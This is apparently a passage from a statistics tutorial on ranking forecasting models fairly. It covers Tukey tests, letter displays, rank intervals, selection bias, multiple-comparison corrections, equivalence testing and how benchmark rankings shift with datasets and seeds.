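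Demšar later moved towards Armstrong's position. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2017), which he co-wrote, calls on machine-learning researchers to replace null-hypothesis tests, including those he recommended in 2006, with Bayesian analysis. Bayesian methods can estimate the probability that one model is better than another, which a p-value does not measure. But the researcher still has to decide whether to compare a combined forecast with its typical component or its best one.

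## Turning pairwise results into a ranking

Readers of a forecasting paper usually want an ordered list of models, but pairwise tests often don't supply one. In the running example, A and B both have a significantly lower mean RMSE than D under Tukey's HSD, while C does not differ significantly from any other model. "Not significantly different" can't be read as "equal" here, because A and D would then both equal C, and so equal each other, which contradicts the significant difference between them.

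Two gaps can each be smaller than the HSD while their sum is larger. The HSD here is 0.060. C's mean is 0.05 above A's and D's is 0.04 above C's, so neither difference is significant, but D's mean is 0.09 above A's, which is significant. C's true mean may be close to A's, close to D's or somewhere between them, and ten runs are too few to tell.

### Letter displays

Many papers summarize pairwise tests by putting letters beside the means. Two models have no letter in common if they differ significantly:

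| Model | Mean RMSE | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | a |
| B | 1.02 | a |
| C | 1.05 | ab |
| D | 1.09 | b |

When every pair has the same threshold, you can easily work out the letters by hand. You sort the means, then give one letter to each stretch of neighbours whose two ends don't differ significantly, skipping any stretch that lies inside a longer such stretch. A to C is one stretch that gets a letter, and C to D is another.

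The letters do not mark classes of equal models. *Re-engineering CLDs*, part of the documentation for the R package emmeans, shows this with simulated data, where the true means are known. Two of the seven treatments have the same true mean, 16, but share no symbol, which is a false positive. One of these two shares a symbol with three treatments whose true mean is 15 and with another whose true mean is 17. The treatment with mean 17 had only two observations, so the test could separate it from just one of the other six.

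*Computational Intelligence based Land-use Allocation Approaches for Mixed Use Areas* (2025), which compares optimization algorithms over five runs each, correctly explains that algorithms with a common letter are "not significantly different". It then says the letters identify "statistically equivalent groups", which is a much stronger claim. If the running example had five runs per model and the same means, all four models would get the letter a, including A and D.

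The statistician Hans-Peter Piepho, quoted in *A5. Compact Letter Display (CLD)*, recommends a caption with only the positive finding, that means without a common letter are significantly different. The letters don't show the size of each difference, so a table of differences with intervals is more useful if there is room for one.

### Rank intervals

Pairwise results can also give each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is $k$ minus the number significantly worse:

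$$L_i = 1+\#\{j:\ \bar{y}_i-\bar{y}_j \ge \text{HSD}\}, \qquad U_i = k-\#\{j:\ \bar{y}_j-\bar{y}_i \ge \text{HSD}\}.$$

| Model | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | D | 1–3 |
| B | none | D | 1–3 |
| C | none | none | 1–4 |
| D | A, B | none | 3–4 |

*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) proved that such intervals contain all the true ranks at once with at least the chosen confidence. This follows because Tukey's intervals contain every true difference in 95 per cent of experiments. When they do, every significant comparison has the right direction, so the number of models truly better than a given one is at least the number the test found.

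The intervals are wider than necessary if no two true means are exactly equal. Suppose ten models are almost tied, and the test wrongly declares the model with the highest sample mean worse than the one with the lowest. This excludes only first place for the model with the highest mean and last place for the one with the lowest, and those probably aren't their true ranks. Al Mohamad and colleagues calculate that if exact ties are ruled out, Tukey's test on ten models can be run at the 0.158 level and still cover all ten ranks with 95 per cent confidence. The chance of a false pairwise finding is then no longer held to 5 per cent.

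They applied the method to 61 Dutch hospitals that operate on abdominal aneurysms. For the type of surgery performed, only seven hospitals could be ranked first, at 90 per cent confidence. For deaths within 30 days, almost every hospital's interval ran from rank 1 to rank 61. They attributed these wide intervals to a lack of real differences rather than low power, citing a p-value of 0.951 from a test for variation between hospitals. That doesn't follow, because an imprecise comparison can easily produce both wide intervals and a large p-value.

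*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same counting rule but also offers narrower answers for researchers who don't need the whole ranking. An interval for the rank of one model chosen in advance has to account for only $k-1$ comparisons. A confidence set for the top $\tau$ lists every model that could be among them. In the running example, A, B and C could each be first according to Tukey's test, while Hsu's method, which is designed to identify the best model, leaves only A and B.

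Their method gives each difference its own standard error. In one example, they rank five American localities by how far children from poor families rise in the income distribution. Jordan ranks fourth, but its estimate has a standard error five times those of the places ranked second and third, so its true rank could be anywhere from second to fifth.

Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) add in *csranks*, an article on the accompanying software, that the method allows correlated estimates, whereas the software of Al Mohamad and colleagues assumes independent, normally distributed ones. Allowing correlation matters for forecasters because they often test every model on the same data. However, the csranks method's guarantee is only approximate in small samples, such as ten runs. For balanced, independent runs with similar scatter, Tukey's threshold is safer. In the earlier example with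 ten shared data splits, the blocked version of Tukey's test had a threshold of 0.027, which places A and B in ranks 1–2, C third and D fourth.

Mogstad and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in Seattle that helped families move to "high-mobility" neighbourhoods, defined as the top third by estimated mobility. Those neighbourhoods did not have significantly higher mobility than the others, so one can't be confident that the families moved somewhere better. But a noisy estimate is still a better guide than none for families choosing where to live. Similarly, it is reasonable for a forecaster who must deploy one model to use the top-ranked one even when its interval is wide, but not to publish it as the best.

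All these intervals assume that the researcher fixed the amount of data in advance. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and checked it 200 times as results came in. Ordinary 95 per cent rank intervals were wrong at some point in 30 to 51 per cent of the simulations. A researcher who keeps adding seeds until one model is significantly ahead has the same problem.

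Their remedy measures evidence by the wealth of an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit and bets on each test question that one model will outscore another. If that model is not better, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that this wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, however often anyone checks. The method discards a possible ordering of the models once the average wealth from bets against it reaches 20, and reports only what the remaining orderings agree on. It needs scores between 0 and 1, such as Brier scores. It also needs questions that are in random order or drawn independently, so it doesn't suit a sequence of forecast dates.

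### The winner's luck

The model at the top of a table usually owes part of its position to luck. With $k$ equally good models and normal errors, the best sample mean will on average beat the true mean by

$$k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

standard errors. This is 1.03 for four models and 1.54 for ten. If ten identical models each have ten runs and a run standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.0158, so the winner will look about 0.024 better than it is.

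Real differences between the models reduce the bias but don't remove it. If the true means in the running example were 1.00, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.09, the winner's sample mean would still be about 0.006 too low on average.

The significance threshold in Tukey's test accounts for this selection, but the test doesn't correct the estimated size of the gap. Requiring significance can make the exaggeration worse. If the true gap between two models is 0.04 and the threshold is 0.060, every significant result in the right direction overstates the gap by at least 50%.

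To remove this bias, the researcher can pick the winner from the first batch, retrain it with new seeds and report only the new scores. The new scores did not affect which model was picked, so their mean is unbiased. For ten identical models, the expected lead of 0.024 falls to zero. The main rival needs fresh runs too, because second place among ten identical models also looks about one standard error better than it is. If the winner was lucky in its test period rather than its seeds, only a new test period will reveal it. When retraining is impractical, Mogstad and colleagues mention methods by Andrews and others for inferring the winner's true score from the original data.

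Reporting each model's best seed makes the bias much worse. The best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard *deviations* better than the model's mean, or 0.077 in the example. With ten identical models, picking the winner by its best seed means taking the best of 100 runs, which is about 0.125 too low, five times the bias from comparing means. Extra runs increase this bias, whereas they reduce the bias from comparing means. Researchers who run their own model more often than its rivals also give it an advantage. If one model has 25 seeds and an identical rival has five, the first model's best seed will be about 0.04 better on average.

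Choosing a seed by its validation score is fine. Training ten times and keeping one model then counts as a single run, and its test score is unbiased.

The same bias arises when researchers tune a method on the test set. *Monotone-Constrained Diffusion Models for Long-Horizon Production Forecasting*, the oil and gas study by Abraha and Lucet, includes an early comparison of three ways of adding artificial training data. They tried eight amounts of artificial data with each method and kept the one with the lowest error on 41 test wells. The resulting errors were 2.5 to 9.6 per cent lower than the error of a baseline that had only one try. They warn that these reductions are optimistic and that 41 wells are too few to separate the methods.

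### Counting all the comparisons

Tukey's test controls the family-wise error rate within one table of scores, but forecasting papers rarely contain only one. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, describe the usual format for long-term forecasting, which has four horizons and two metrics, MSE and MAE, for every dataset. The full number of comparisons is

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\times\text{horizons}\times\text{datasets}\times\text{metrics}.$$

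Four models on six datasets give $6\times4\times6\times2 = 288$ comparisons, and ten models give 2,160.

If all the models were equally good, a researcher who ran Tukey's test separately in each of the 48 cells would have a 5 per cent chance of a false positive in each one, and about 2.4 cells would contain a false difference on average. The chance of at least one false positive would be 91 per cent if the cells were independent. They are not independent, because MSE and MAE come from the same forecasts. Even if the two metrics always agreed, leaving 24 independent cells, the chance would be 71 per cent.

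The ranking can also depend on which cells of a results table an author emphasizes. In an illustrative table by Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, one method has the lowest MSE at all four horizons of a transformer-temperature dataset, and another has the lowest MAE at all four. An author who picks the metric after seeing these results can name either method as the winner. The MSEs at the shortest horizon are also nearly equal, at 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 for the three methods.

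Running Tukey's test at level $0.05/48$ in each cell would control the error rate for the whole paper. But it would raise the threshold in the running example from 0.060 to about 0.093, and even A and D would no longer differ significantly.

A hierarchical procedure loses less power because it tests the most important questions first. The researcher might start with the average loss over all datasets, then test one named dataset, then a single horizon. Each test can use the full 0.05 level, provided that the order is fixed beforehand and testing stops at the first non-significant result. The chance of any false positive is at most 5 per cent, because testing continues past the first true null hypothesis only if that hypothesis is wrongly rejected. The drawback is that a non-significant result early in the sequence prevents all later tests.

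If the aim is to map where models differ, controlling the false discovery rate makes more sense. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and declares it and all the smaller ones significant. Under independence and some forms of positive dependence, at most 5 per cent of the discoveries are false on average. That average doesn't protect any particular cell, though. It also gives authors a reason to include weak baselines. If 40 of 48 tests are easy wins over poor models, the next comparison needs a p-value of only 0.043.

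In Abraha and Lucet's main results, the number of significant differences depends on the correction used. They compared their model with three baselines in three regions on two metrics, making 18 tests, and applied no correction. Thirteen p-values were below 0.05, one of them in favour of a baseline. They note that nine would survive a Bonferroni correction. Applying Benjamini–Hochberg to their published p-values keeps all thirteen. The choice of correction matters most for PatchTST, the strongest baseline. Three of the six comparisons with it were significant before correction, including the one in its favour, and only one survives Bonferroni.

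### Showing that two models perform alike

Authors often want to claim that a cheap model is as good as an expensive one. A non-significant difference can't support this, but an equivalence test can. The researcher first states a margin $\delta$, the largest difference in true means that would still be unimportant. The null hypothesis is then that the models differ by at least $\delta$, and the evidence has to overturn it. The models count as equivalent at the 0.05 level if

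$$\frac{\delta-|\bar{y}_i-\bar{y}_j|}{\text{SE}} > t_{0.95},$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference. This combines two one-sided tests, one for each direction, and gives the same answer as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

For A and B, that interval runs from −0.018 to 0.058. With a margin of 0.03, the two models are neither significantly different nor shown to be equivalent, so the comparison is inconclusive. Ten runs of each could not establish equivalence within 0.03 even if the sample means were identical, because the interval extends 0.038 on either side. The researcher would need about 107 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that two truly equal models are within 0.02 of each other.

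With enough runs, two models can be both significantly different and equivalent. The errors of iTransformer and NLinear on the temperature data differed by 0.0004, or 3.4 standard errors. The 90 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 0.0002 to 0.0006, well inside an equivalence margin of 0.004, which is 1 per cent of the error.

The margin should come from the use of the forecasts, such as the smallest change in error that would alter how much electricity a utility buys. Choosing the margin after seeing the interval invalidates the test. Searching many pairs for some that pass requires a correction for multiple comparisons, but claiming that all the models in a set are equivalent does not, because every pair has to pass. A simulated example from emmeans tests every pair with a margin of 1 and no correction. One treatment passes as equivalent to two others, although its true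 mean differs from theirs by 1, because its sample mean happened to be about 0.7 too low.

### How much published rankings move

The choice of datasets can change which model ranks first. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked 13 methods, from exponential smoothing to then-current neural networks, on every possible selection from a collection of benchmarks. With four datasets, a typical number for published papers, six of the 13 methods came first on at least one selection, and ten reached the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40 per cent.

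These percentages show what someone could achieve by deliberately choosing favorable datasets, not how often papers mislead. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, so if the methods had been equally good, nearly all of them would have won on at least one set of four. Only six could, which is evidence that the methods really differ. The study is a good reason to distrust a narrow win on four datasets, but not to think that rankings are arbitrary.

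Seeds can move a ranking too, as in Abraha and Lucet's comparison of six models under three random starts. Two of the six, the pretrained Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, give the same forecasts every time:

| Model | Mean MSE | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.357 | 0.003 |
| iTransformer | 0.362 | 0.001 |
| SIMS-TS | 0.474 | 0.016 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.520 | 0 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.526 | 0 |
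| CSDI | 0.604 | 0.061 |

CSDI's rank changed between seeds, which reordered the bottom half, but the top three places were the same under every seed. That consistency is weak evidence for their order, because two equally good models would finish in the same order under all three seeds a quarter of the time. The gap between PatchTST and iTransformer is also not significant in a Welch t test ($p \approx 0.09$). CSDI's last place is just as uncertain. Even without a correction for multiple comparisons, only PatchTST and iTransformer are significantly better than CSDI, so it could rank anywhere from 3 to 6.

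The rankings in Abraha and Lucet's study depended on the data split and the training budget as well as the seeds. On gas wells in Pennsylvania, PatchTST's mean squared error was 0.7 per cent lower than that of their model on one split into training and test wells, and 2.0 per cent higher on another. Training PatchTST for 200 passes through the data instead of 20 reversed two of its six comparisons with their model. More seeds would not have exposed either problem, because all the runs in a table share the same split and training budget.

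Some rankings are much steadier. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) altered real series to strengthen features such as trend, and regenerated the resulting test sets ten times. The forecasting models ranked in the same order all ten times on two of three test collections, and in almost the same order on the third. But the models and source series stayed fixed, so this shows only that the random alterations had little influence. The paper also ran a harder test, checking whether a ranking carried over to datasets left out of it. The three models with the best overall scores included the most accurate one in 138 of 211 such cases (65 per cent). Three picked at random from the six or seven pretrained models would include it at most half the time.
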